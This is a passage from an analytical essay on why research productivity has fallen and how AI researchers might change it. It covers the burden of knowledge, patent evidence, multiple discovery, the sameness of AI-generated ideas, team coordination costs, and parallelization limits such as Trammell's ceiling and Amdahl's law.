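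He also found that in fields where patents built on a deeper body of earlier work, inventors were more specialized and worked in larger teams, but they weren't noticeably older at their first patent. His model had predicted this, because people would avoid a field that required extra years of study for the same pay. Inventors in deeper fields therefore specialize more narrowly instead of studying longer.

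The delay is larger among the most accomplished scientists and inventors. In *Age and Great Invention* (2010), Jones found that Nobel laureates and famous inventors started producing major ideas about eight years later at the end of the 20th century than at its beginning. They did not make up for the late start by being more productive later in life.

An eight-year delay takes up about a fifth of a 40-year career. That loss is serious but tiny compared with a 41-fold fall in research productivity, and some of the delay may have other causes, such as the wait for a permanent academic job. If the burden of knowledge explains much of the decline, it must be because it makes researchers narrower. A specialist may never learn that a neighbouring field solved the same problem years ago. Jones's evidence shows that researchers have become narrower, but we can't tell from it how many discoveries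 have been lost as a result.

### Less able researchers

The number of researchers may also have grown faster than the supply of people who are very good at research. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimated that the average ability of US researchers fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017, while the share of the labour force in research tripled.

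No test of research ability covers that whole period, so Ekerdt and Wu inferred ability from pay. Researchers' earnings became more unequal, as you would expect if the profession was recruiting from further down the range of ability. People who left research for other graduate jobs also earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that researchers on the margin were less able than average. Ekerdt and Wu fitted a model to these patterns in which people choose whether to go to college and then whether to do research. Most of the fall in average ability came from the expansion of college education. A smaller share of graduates went into research in 2017 than in 1960, which slightly raised the average.

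Pay is an imperfect guide to ability because earnings can spread out for many other reasons. In an appendix to the paper, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) added two kinds of evidence that don't depend on pay. One comes from an aptitude test given to two generations of young Americans about 18 years apart. Scientists and engineers in the later generation had lower and more widely spread scores than those in the earlier one, but scores in other occupations did not shift this way.

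Ekerdt and Wu also compare inventors by the decade of their first patent. In the early years of their careers, inventors who started in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after allowing for the year of the patent. Differences in technology and in the number of co-inventors explain almost none of the gap. Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that the burden of knowledge could explain some of it, because inventors with more to learn may take longer to become productive. The patent data alone can't distinguish less able inventors from equally able ones with more to learn.

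They call the loss of ability transitional because it stops when the share of people in research stops growing. Earlier estimates treated it as a permanent feature of knowledge. Removing this loss from the estimates makes the predicted long-run growth rate 1.85 times as high, which is equivalent to dividing β by 1.85. An economy growing at the higher rate would double its income relative to one growing at the lower rate about every 138 years.

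### More patents, but not more growth

The explanations so far all accept that researchers now find fewer ideas for the same effort. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They point out that Bloom and colleagues measured only growth, so they had to assume that ideas move with it. Fort and colleagues used patents as a direct measure of ideas. They matched US patents to confidential census records of every private US firm with employees, from 1977 to 2021, and studied separately how research leads to patents and how patents lead to growth.

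Between 1977 and 2017, the number of patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending increased. Two measures of quality also rose: citations from other firms, and "breakthrough" patents, which differ from earlier patents but resemble later ones. Earlier economists had found a decline partly because they studied publicly traded firms or manufacturers. Among publicly traded firms, patents per dollar did fall, though the quality measures rose. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73% in the 1970s to 12% in the 2010s, as invention moved to information and professional services.

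Fort and colleagues also followed individual firms over time. In the late 1970s, a firm that doubled its research spending could expect about 20% more patents. By the mid-2010s, it could expect about 39% more. Returns still diminish, but less steeply. These estimates aren't causal, since a firm may spend more because it already has a promising idea. But that could explain the trend only if the effect had grown stronger over the decades, which would be odd if good ideas were running out.

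Patents also remained useful to the firms that held them. Firms whose stock of patents grew faster had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link was strongest in the most recent years. The part of growth not explained by patents or other firm characteristics declined, especially after 2002. Fort and colleagues mention that factors besides ideas can affect growth, including regulation, market structure and climate. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, similarly suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell.

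Some of the disagreement arises because ideas per researcher and percentage growth per researcher are different measures. Suppose ten researchers add two ideas to a stock of 100, and later a hundred researchers add 20 to a stock of 1,000. Each researcher produces as many ideas as before and the stock still grows by 2%, but research productivity as Bloom and colleagues define it has fallen tenfold. So patents per dollar can hold steady or rise even while that measure falls. But they can't easily rise if β is 3.1. If patents are a fair count of ideas, β for ideas is below 1, and something that happens after invention accounts for the rest of the slowdown.

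The weak point in this evidence is its use of patents to count ideas. Many important ideas are never patented, and firms' reasons for patenting have changed since the 1970s. The steady link between patents and firms' growth answers part of this worry, since worthless patents should have weakened it. But a firm can also raise its sales by taking customers from rivals, which adds nothing to the overall economy. Fort and colleagues suggest that the unexplained slowdown may partly reflect firms gaining less from one another's ideas. If so, some of what looks like a problem outside research would actually be a problem with ideas.

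### Are discoveries less disruptive?

In *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk measured whether new discoveries replace earlier work or consolidate it. They scored about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents on a scale from −1 to 1, using citations in the five years after publication. If later papers cite a discovery but not the work it built on, it has apparently replaced that work, and its score rises towards 1. If they cite both, it has consolidated the earlier work, and its score falls towards −1. Papers that cite only the earlier work pull the score towards zero.

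Important papers can have low scores. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62, but a 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham scores −0.22, even though it made quantum calculations about electrons practical and helped Kohn win a Nobel Prize.

Park and colleagues found that the average disruptiveness score of papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field. For patents, it fell by 79% to 92% from 1980 to 2010, depending on the field. They doubted that a shortage of easy discoveries was the cause, since fields were unlikely to all run out at the same time. They gave more weight to researchers drawing on a narrower range of earlier work, which fits the burden of knowledge. However, the number of highly disruptive papers and patents barely changed. The average fell because people published far more of the others.

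Vincent Holst, Andres Algaba and colleagues argued in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) that the decline came largely from incomplete records. If a database has no reference list for a paper, it can't record later work as citing both the paper and its references, so a single citation gives the paper the maximum disruptiveness score of 1. Missing lists are more common for older papers, which makes the past look more disruptive. When Holst and colleagues removed these papers, most of the decline disappeared.

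Park, Leahey and Funk replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) that their critics' database had nearly three times as many papers without references as their own, partly because it included types of document with poor records. They still found a decline when they used the critics' database and exclusions. The critics' own regression, which was built to correct for missing references, also showed a decline.

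That reply makes it hard to dismiss the whole decline as an error, but the decline's size remains in doubt. In a sample of millions, a tiny change can be statistically significant, although Park and colleagues argue that this one also matters in practice. Reference lists have also grown longer, and Alexander Petersen and colleagues showed in *The Disruption Index Is Biased by Citation Inflation* (2024) that longer lists lower the scores, because a paper that cites more work is more likely to cite both a discovery and the earlier work it built on. Park and colleagues had tried to correct for this in 2023 and still found a decline.

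Even if research really has become less disruptive, progress need not slow much. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the efficiency gains in AI software to many small improvements rather than to a few breakthroughs such as the transformer.

### What AI researchers would inherit

A population of AI researchers could avoid most of the training that each human researcher needs, because every copy starts with what the original learned. Each new model has more to learn as the literature grows, but its developer can train it once and then run millions of copies.

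Copies also have less need to specialize. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported more insights from across fields when they used AI. These are users' own impressions of a tool, published by a company that sells it. If the burden slows research mainly by using up researchers' years, AI saves about a fifth of a career per researcher. The benefit could be much larger if the main problem is that researchers become too narrow, but there is no good estimate of that.

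AI copies would also avoid the fall in average ability. We can roughly estimate the effect using the thousandfold jump in research effort from the last section. With λ at 1 and β at 3.1, ten years at the higher level produced about 154 years of progress. Ekerdt and Wu's result implies dividing β by 1.85, which lowers it to about 1.7 and raises the total to about 255 years. A more cautious method subtracts the yearly loss of ability, about 1.2%, from the 4.3% growth in research effort that Bloom and colleagues measured. That gives a β of about 2.2 and about 200 years of progress.

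Intrinsic difficulty remains, and how much it matters depends on the field. If the research workforce grew 25-fold, a possible yearly rate for AI given in the last section, that growth would offset the added difficulty of about 24 more doublings for chips at their historical rate. For the whole economy's technology, it would offset only one and a half doublings with β at 3.1, or nearly three with β at 1.7. The chip figure is surely too high, because transistors cannot shrink below the size of atoms. AI might also make some problems easier by giving researchers new methods, as may have happened in cancer research before the mid-1980s. Economists call a technology that does this widely an "invention of a method of invention", and Codreanu and colleagues treat whether AI is one as an open question.

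The trend towards less disruptive research may continue with AI. Developers train models on existing papers, and some critics expect these models to steer researchers towards familiar approaches. The scientists in Google's survey reported a shift towards safer questions, but we can't tell from their answers whether AI caused it.

If Fort and colleagues are right, AI researchers would also face whatever obstacles now stand between inventions and growth. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank where Goldschlag works, explains why this matters. If Bloom and colleagues have the right diagnosis, the economy needs more and better researchers, and AI can supply them. But if the main obstacles come after the invention, an AI population could produce far more patents than humanity does without raising growth in proportion. A similar problem has already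 appeared within research, where scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

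## Multiple discovery and duplicated work

Any large backlog of hypotheses will contain duplicates. The ideas production function accounts for duplication only through λ, whose value economists mostly assume. A more direct way to study duplication is to look at multiple discovery, in which two or more people or groups independently make the same finding.

### The historical record

Newton and Leibniz independently developed calculus, as Darwin and Wallace did the theory of natural selection. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas (1922) listed 148 such cases. They concluded that once an invention's preconditions are in place, it becomes inevitable and doesn't depend on any single inventor.

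The sociologist Robert Merton held that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*), so discoveries made by only one person are the exceptions that need explaining. For example, many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton pointed out that the idea of multiple discovery also had many discoverers, including Macaulay, Engels and Einstein.

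In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011), Mark Lemley, a patent lawyer at Stanford, argued that almost every important technology came from separate teams working at about the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray made patent filings for the telephone on the same day. One historian describes eight inventors of the steamboat, of whom the public remembers only Robert Fulton.

Lemley gives several reasons for this. A new demand sets many people to work on the same problem at once, and a sudden improvement in a component, such as a cheaper battery, can make a whole group of products practical in the same year. Most inventions are also one step in a long series, so everyone who knows the twelfth step is ready to try the thirteenth. Physics also limits which designs can work.

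### Were they the same discovery?

Some of these cases look like weaker examples of independent invention when examined closely. By Lemley's own account, Edison found a better filament for a light bulb that Sawyer and Man had developed, and they had built on still earlier work. Those inventors were improving on one another's designs, so they weren't working independently.

John Howells and Ron Katznelson attacked Lemley's history more broadly. Lemley complained in *Lemley Responds* (2011) that their critique was full of insults, and they answered on the patent-law site IPWatchdog (2011). For example, Lemley had treated James Watt's steam engine as a simultaneous invention, partly because someone else held a very similar patent. Howells and Katznelson replied that if a court upheld Watt's patent despite an earlier one, Watt had invented something different. They also wrote that a sentence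 Lemley quoted from a book about Watt does not appear in the book.

Whether this objection matters depends on the question. Patent courts look for fine distinctions, and two engines can be legally different while doing the same job. They can count as one invention if we're asking whether steam power would have arrived without Watt. But to measure how much work was wasted, we should count them as two, because the second engine may do something the first can't. Lemley himself notes that inventors trying to avoid Watt's patents produced the design that finally made steam engines practical.

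Mathematics has clearer cases of multiple discovery. Seki Takakazu in Japan and Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland both found the sequence now called the Bernoulli numbers, which is specific enough that they clearly made the same discovery. Their work appeared in 1712 and 1713, respectively, and historians who looked for contact between the two traditions think the discoveries were independent.

### How common are multiples?

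A list of famous cases where people independently made the same discovery can't show how common such cases are, because it leaves out the discoveries that only one person made. Michaël Bikard, who studies innovation, built a more systematic collection by looking for papers that later scientists regularly cite side by side, which suggests that they credit both with the same finding. His method still misses any case in which one team gave up or got no credit.

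Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied biologists who lost the race to publish a protein's structure. Biologists deposit these structures in a shared databank, so researchers can see when two teams worked on the same one. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy reports that 2.9% of the proteins were multiple discoveries, close to what the sociologist Warren Hagstrom found in 1974.

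That is far from Lemley's "almost all". Part of the gap comes from his choice of famous technologies, which attract more competitors than an ordinary protein does. The protein count also probably misses some duplicated work, since a team that hears of a rival may drop the project and leave no record. Merton's claim is harder to test because it concerns what other scientists would have found if the first discoverer had not, which can't be determined by counting finished discoveries.

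### A model based on chance

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton showed that chance alone could produce much of this pattern. Suppose that many people each have a small chance of making a particular finding, and that on average m of them succeed independently. The number who succeed then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare, independent events:

P(exactly k people succeed) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

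Setting k = 0 gives e^(−m), the chance that nobody makes the finding. The chance that at least one person makes it is therefore 1 − e^(−m).

| Average successes per finding (m) | Chance that someone makes it | Share of completed findings made more than once |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 5% |
| 1 | 63% | 42% |
| 3 | 95% | 84% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

If ten times as many researchers work on the same set of problems, m might rise from 1 to 10. They would then make only 58% more distinct findings, and nine out of ten successes would be duplicates.

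Merton thought that some of this repetition was worthwhile, because a discovery can go unnoticed until somebody makes it again, and a second discovery helps to confirm the first. He wanted to find the best amount of duplication, beyond which more attempts hardly improve the odds. In Simonton's model, raising m from 1 to 3 adds 32 percentage points to the chance of success, but raising it from 3 to 10 adds only 5. A human research agency would rarely pay for those last 5 points, but cheap AI labour might make them worthwhile if the problem is important enough.

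We can also use the model to estimate m from the share of completed findings that are multiples. If that share is 2.9%, m is about 0.06, and scientists make only about 6% of the findings they could make in the period. Ten times as many researchers would then make nearly eight times as many findings. A hundred times as many researchers would make about 17 times as many findings, which is almost all of those possible in the period.

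This calculation, however, depends heavily on its assumptions. Simonton also simulated versions in which findings run out, researchers hear about one another's successes and failures, or some findings are easier than others. All of them produced the same pattern of double and triple discoveries, but they gave different estimates of how many findings nobody makes. We therefore can't use the record of multiples to estimate how much a larger workforce would have left to find.

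Real researchers also crowd into some problems and neglect others. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, searched more than 40 million papers for cases in which several papers independently displaced the same earlier work in later citations. They took the results as support for Merton's main argument, but the distribution had a long tail that a Poisson model does not predict. One explanation is that this unevenness makes m vary greatly from one finding to another.

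Crowding can greatly reduce how much researchers discover. Suppose m still averages 1, but a tenth of the possible findings get 9.1 successes each and the rest get 0.1. Researchers would make only 19% of the possible findings, compared with 63% if they spread out evenly.

### Timing and ability

Multiple discoveries are good evidence that the timing of a discovery depends heavily on what is already known. If two people independently reach the same result within a year or two, after centuries in which nobody did, something recent probably made it possible. AI researchers will therefore have to make some discoveries before they can make others, however many copies are running.

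But multiples don't show that every discovery was about to happen. When m is 1, two-fifths of completed findings are multiples, yet researchers miss more than a third of the findings they could have made. Merton acknowledged that historians usually know nothing about the people who tried and failed to make a discovery. Without knowing how many failed, nobody can say how many researchers a problem needs before a solution becomes likely. Some rediscoveries also come long after the original discovery. Pappus stated a theorem about the volumes of solids around the year 300, and historians have credited Paul Guldin with finding it independently in the early 17th century.

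Multiple discoveries also don't show that ability is irrelevant. Merton noticed that great scientists had taken part in many of them, and concluded that a genius does the work of a considerable number of less talented people. In Simonton's model, m is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each one succeeds, so one researcher with a 10% chance adds as much to m as a hundred with a 0.1% chance. More copies of an AI system can likewise make up for a low chance of success, unless that chance is zero.

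### Copies with the same blind spots

To see how much shared blind spots could limit a population of copies, suppose one model attempts a large set of problems. Each attempt has a 1% chance of success on half of the problems and no chance on the other half. The table compares this model with a population of researchers who have a 0.5% chance on every problem, which gives the same average success rate.

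| Attempts per problem | Solved by copies with a blind spot | Solved with an even 0.5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 32% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 100% |

The two score the same on a test that allows one attempt per problem. The difference is still modest at a hundred attempts, but after a thousand the copies have solved every problem they ever will, and the other 999,000 attempts solve nothing new.

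A second model would help far more than another million copies of the first. If it also has a 1% chance of solving each problem in half of the set, but its half is chosen independently at random, a thousand attempts by each model at every problem would solve 75% of the set. If both models learned from much the same text and the second can solve only a tenth of what the first cannot, the total would be only 55%.

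The example is extreme. A real model may have a tiny chance of solving a hard problem rather than none, and new tools, experimental results or further training can change that chance. But a milder form of the same ceiling appears whenever success rates differ widely between problems.

Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue for this reason in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, drawing on the philosophy of science, that developers should build communities of different AI systems. They write that if a model's training data lack some fact about a chemical interaction, asking the model to criticise its own work won't help much, because the critic generally lacks the same fact. Merton's point about confirmation is therefore weaker for AI, since two copies that agree may share an error.

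They also warn that a uniform community can settle on an answer too early. For decades most doctors blamed peptic ulcers on stomach acid, and an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few researchers kept pursuing the bacterial theory, which turned out to be right. A million copies of one AI researcher that interpreted the study the same way might all have dropped the theory.

Singer and Garzino Demo describe three ways to make AI researchers differ. The easiest is to add randomness to a model's choice of words. Developers can also give copies different instructions, so that one approaches a social crisis as an economist and another as a political theorist. The deepest differences come from training models on different data or giving them different architectures. They support their case with history and mathematical models of group problem-solving, but they don't measure how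 much blind spots overlap in practice.

### How much AI ideas repeat

In an early study of duplication, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had an AI system generate 4,000 short research ideas on each of seven topics about language models. They converted each idea into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and counted it as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea exceeded 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. Only about 200 of the 4,000 were distinct, and the number had levelled off, so generating more would have added little.

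The same system's ideas averaged 5.6 out of 10 for novelty when experts judged them one at a time without knowing their source, compared with 4.8 for ideas by 49 human researchers. The researchers probably didn't submit their best ideas, since most thought of one on the spot and, on average, they ranked it only in the top 43% of their own. Even so, a system can beat individual researchers on novelty and still run out of new ideas quickly, which is a small version of the gap between being superhuman at every task and out-inventing all of humanity.

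Those results come from 2024 models. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of systems, collecting 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers was above 0.8. Different models also resembled one another, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models gave exactly the same motto when asked for one for a social media page about success and wealth. Jiang and colleagues warned that combining several models may not produce real diversity if the models had similar training.

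*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that these figures lack a proper comparison. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests as their reference for low similarity, but answers to the same request naturally share a subject, vocabulary and format even if they express different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of answers with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8. The original answers exceeded that level two to three times as often, so some real sameness remains. Neither team collected human answers to the same requests, so we don't know whether people's answers would have been more varied.

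Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. In 750 new answers from 15 models, 80.5% used the river, and the rest used many rarer images. Answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 subjects they tried, so this example makes models look more repetitive than they usually are. The rare answers matter for research because they show that a model can produce other ideas, even if it seldom does.

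### AI teams against human teams

Individual ideas can be good even when ideas across a population are similar. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which has two authors from Microsoft Research, compared 341 ideas from 114 human teams with 4,541 ideas from teams of AI agents. The teams had three or six members and worked on six problems, some practical, such as reducing plastic waste, and others fanciful, such as a pandemic that spreads when people say "sorry".

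Human teams had up to 12 minutes for each problem. Hu and colleagues used a language model to rewrite every idea in the same plain style, so that the quality of the writing wouldn't reveal the idea's source. Five human raters then scored the ideas for novelty and usefulness, and the creativity score was novelty multiplied by usefulness.

AI teams averaged 0.297 and human teams 0.151. The difference is 1.50 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which would put the average AI idea above about 93% of human ideas if the scores followed a bell curve. Nearly all of the advantage came from novelty, as usefulness was about equal. The best 5% of AI ideas averaged 0.53, compared with 0.37 for the best 5% of human ideas.

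This is strong evidence that AI teams can beat small groups of people at quick brainstorming. But the humans were mostly students and other volunteers from university mailing lists, and 12 minutes is very little time for a hard problem. The study also doesn't show how many different ideas the AI teams had. Hu and colleagues removed exact duplicates, but near-copies could stay in, and the raters judged each idea separately. With about 750 AI ideas per problem, many variations on a few good themes could have produced the same high average.

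Adding agents didn't help either. Teams of six GPT-4.1 agents scored 0.271 and teams of three scored 0.280, a difference small enough to be chance. Human teams showed the same pattern.

### Making copies differ

There is direct evidence that better instructions can make a model's ideas more varied than people's. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked 99 people for ten fitness product ideas each, and made the same request in 99 separate GPT-4o sessions. They sorted each idea by the kind of fitness it served, the psychological need it met and the form of the product, which gives 810 combinations. With this request, the people covered 208 combinations and the model covered 89.

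Deng and colleagues attribute similar ideas to two separate causes. Every session of a model draws on the same store of knowledge, whereas people each have their own and so start from different places. Within a session, early ideas also pull later ones towards the same theme, a problem that was about as bad in people as in the model.

To vary the starting points, Deng and colleagues gave each session the identity of a randomly chosen ordinary person, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. That alone raised the model's total to 208, matching the human total. Identities of famous fitness entrepreneurs worked less well, reaching 164, perhaps because the model associates such people with similar ideas. The researchers then also told the model to list short titles and revise them to be more different before writing out the ideas. In a comparison of 83 participants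 per group, the model with both changes covered 240 combinations and people covered 196. People who followed a similar procedure did no better than before.

Without such instructions, newer models may do worse than older ones. Deng and colleagues took the first ideas from groups of ten people or ten model sessions and counted how many of 28 categories they covered. People covered about 14, GPT-4o about 9, and the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol about 4, where the lowest possible score is 3.

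*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) is less favourable to AI. In its experiments on product ideas, better instructions also increased variety, but people working without AI still produced the most diverse ideas. The choice of measure may explain part of the disagreement. Deng and colleagues found that embeddings exaggerate the human advantage, because people word the same idea in many ways while a model describes different ideas in similar language. In their example, a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope had a similarity of 0.71 mainly because the model had given both sensors and an app.

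Even if Deng and colleagues are right, covering more kinds of fitness product is different from solving more research problems. A new identity can help a model that knows enough to solve a problem but habitually starts with the wrong approach. It can't supply knowledge the model lacks, so some blind spots would remain until developers trained a different model or an experiment provided the missing fact. Hu and colleagues found that giving the members of an AI team different identities did not raise the team's creativity score, which also suggests caution.

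*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* reports that ideas became much less diverse when each was generated in a separate session. Within a single session, a model can see what it has already suggested and try something else. Isolated copies can't see each other's suggestions, so thousands of them may produce the same idea.

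## Dividing and coordinating research

The obvious way to keep isolated copies from repeating one another's work is to let them communicate and give each a different part of the research. Human researchers have increasingly worked this way for decades.

### People in teams

Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi (2007), in *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge*, measured team size for 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents. The average science or engineering paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. In the social sciences, the share of papers written by teams rose from 17.5% to 51.5%. In the arts and humanities, single authors still wrote more than 90% of papers.

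Team papers also drew more citations. In science and engineering, they had 1.7 times as many as solo papers in 1955 and 2.1 times as many in 2000. Removing self-citations lowered this advantage by only 5% to 10%. But if a team of four draws 2.1 times the citations of a solo author, each team member accounts for about half as many as the solo author does. This comparison is rough because nobody records how much time each author spent, but it means the rise of teams isn't evidence that researchers produce more per person when they work together. Teams may have become more common because specialists need one another, as the burden of knowledge would predict.

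Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019), in *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology*, used citations to score more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects for disruptiveness. Park and colleagues later applied the same kind of measure to science as a whole. As team size rose from one to 50, disruptiveness fell by 70 percentile points for papers, 50 for software and 30 for patents. Solo authors were about as likely as teams of five to write a highly cited paper, but 72% more likely to write a highly disruptive one. Large teams mostly developed recent, popular ideas, while small teams drew more on older work.

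Most of the effect remained when Wu and colleagues followed the same people between teams of different sizes, which suggests that it isn't mainly due to large teams attracting different people. Differences in topic explained only a small part. The disruption measure is more open to doubt. Petersen and colleagues showed that longer reference lists lower disruption scores, and they argue that this bias also confounds comparisons by team size, because teams and reference lists grew over the same decades.

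If the finding holds, a developer that organised all its AI researchers as one enormous team might get a lot of work that develops existing ideas and little that replaces them. It could instead divide the same copies into thousands of small groups. The best team size may also change as AI improves. In Fourie's model in *AI and the Research Team*, AI first makes larger laboratories worthwhile by lowering the cost of carrying out work, and later shrinks them by taking over the members' tasks.

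### The cost of talking

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later," a rule programmers now call Brooks's law. Newcomers take up the time of the people who teach them, and they add to the number of conversations, because n people form n(n−1)/2 pairs. Ten people form 45 pairs and a thousand form 499,500. The 20 million AI researchers in Chan and colleagues' central estimate would form about 200 trillion.

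Communication can quickly take up most of a growing team's time. If everyone spends 1% of their working time talking to each colleague, a team of 50 spends almost half its time talking and does the work of about 25 people. A team of 100 spends 99% of its time talking and does the work of one person.

Real organisations avoid this by limiting who talks to whom. A group of 1,000 people needs only 999 links if one of them manages all the others, but that manager becomes a bottleneck because spending one minute with each person takes more than 16 hours. Layers of managers solve that problem, but some detail is lost at every layer. Shared documents and databases help because people can leave a result where others will find it.

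AI copies can skip much of the teaching that human researchers need, but they still have to communicate. An agent (an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps) spends computing power on each message it reads, and a summary from another agent leaves out most of what that agent saw.

### Trammell's ceiling

In the ideas production function, if λ is 0.75, a thousand times as many researchers make progress 178 times as fast, and a million times as many make it about 32,000 times as fast, whatever tools they have. The economist Phil Trammell disagrees. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, he argues that today's tools limit how many researchers can usefully work at once.

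If a company doubles its workers, land and equipment, it can build a second copy of its factory and make at least twice as many goods. Doubling the number of researchers doesn't guarantee twice as many new ideas, because two teams could do exactly the same work, and a second copy of a blueprint is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the research into different useful pieces and put the results back together.

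Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to make a factory produce robots faster or more cheaply. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, so the factory could use more engineers. Trammell calls such tools and methods parallelization technology.

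Effective research effort is then the smaller of S, the researchers' total effort, and P, the most effort that today's tools for working together can absorb. If S rises to a thousand times today's research effort but P is only 50 times that effort, then with λ at 0.75, progress speeds up about 19 times instead of 178, and 95% of the researchers add nothing.

P can rise, because researchers can improve their tools. What happens after AI takes over AI research depends on how fast:

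- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as effective research effort grows, the ceiling makes no difference and the standard models hold.
- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than the technological frontier, AI progress still explodes, only later and less steeply.
- If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate, but growth won't keep accelerating.

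This makes r less useful to forecasters. In Trammell's model, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion with a fixed stock of computers, but an r above 1 is no longer enough to establish that one will happen, because r doesn't measure how fast P rises.

Historical data can't settle the matter. Trammell believes that parallelization technology has usually kept up with the number of human researchers, so the shortage of researchers limited progress more. If so, there are few past cases in which the ceiling held progress back. MacAskill and Moorhouse's logarithmic equation allows for something similar, except that adding researchers always speeds up progress somewhat.

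Trammell doesn't expect the ceiling to prevent a large acceleration. Switching from people to AI could raise P a great deal, since copies may be much easier to coordinate and they won't leave to found competitors. AI researchers could also become more able, or more varied than human teams, though today's copies are far too alike. These are reasons to expect a higher ceiling or faster progress beneath it, but nobody knows where the ceiling is. If current tools could already keep a billion AI researchers usefully busy, the ceiling wouldn't matter for years.

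Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period. The problem could be making NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, cheaper to train. Researchers could look for the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in one another's way, then test how much that size changes with better coordination tools.

The experiment would have to separate the efficiency lost by working in parallel from the growing difficulty of the problem, because a bigger group gets further and so reaches improvements that are harder to find. It could compare a hundred agents working for one day with ten agents working for ten days. Both groups put in 100 agent-days, so if the larger one ends up behind, parallel work is the likely cause. Trammell's underlying paper also suggests studying past improvements to NanoGPT to learn which people could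 have found at the same time and which depended on earlier ones.

### Steps that have to wait

Trammell names two bottlenecks in AI research, steps that must happen in sequence and the coordination of thinking. A training run is an example of the first, because each adjustment to a neural network starts from the result of the previous one. More computers allow more runs at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, makes a single run shorter.

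Computer scientists have a formula for this limit, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a share s of a job must happen in sequence and N workers can split the rest perfectly, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Suppose a project would take one worker 100 weeks, including five weeks of steps that must be done one after another. A thousand workers could finish the other 95 weeks of work in less than a day, but they would still need five weeks for the sequential steps, so the project would go about 20 times as fast. A million workers would be hardly any faster.

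Faster thinking changes this, because it shortens the sequential steps as well. The next table gives the results for the same project.

| Workers | Thinking speed | Time needed | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | normal | 5.1 weeks | 20 times |
| 1,000,000 | normal | 5.0 weeks | 20 times |
| 1,000 | 2.5 times normal | 2.0 weeks | 49 times |
| 1,000 | 10 times normal | 0.5 weeks | 196 times |
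| 1,000 | 10 times normal, but one of the five weeks is waiting for an experiment | 1.4 weeks | 71 times |

By the same formula, one worker who thinks a hundred times as fast finishes in a week, much sooner than a million workers thinking at ordinary speed. Developers already sell some of this speed. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a fast mode lets the company's newest models produce text up to 2.5 times as quickly, for twice the price per token. This approach has a limit, shown in the last row of the table, because once thinking is fast, most of the remaining time is spent waiting.

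Amdahl's formula also applies when AI speeds up only some kinds of work. Duraisamy (2025), *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, calculates that if AI made 40% of the work in science 90 times as fast, all the work together would get done only about 1.65 times as fast. Duraisamy calls this analysis simplistic because the mix of bottlenecks can change as AI improves.

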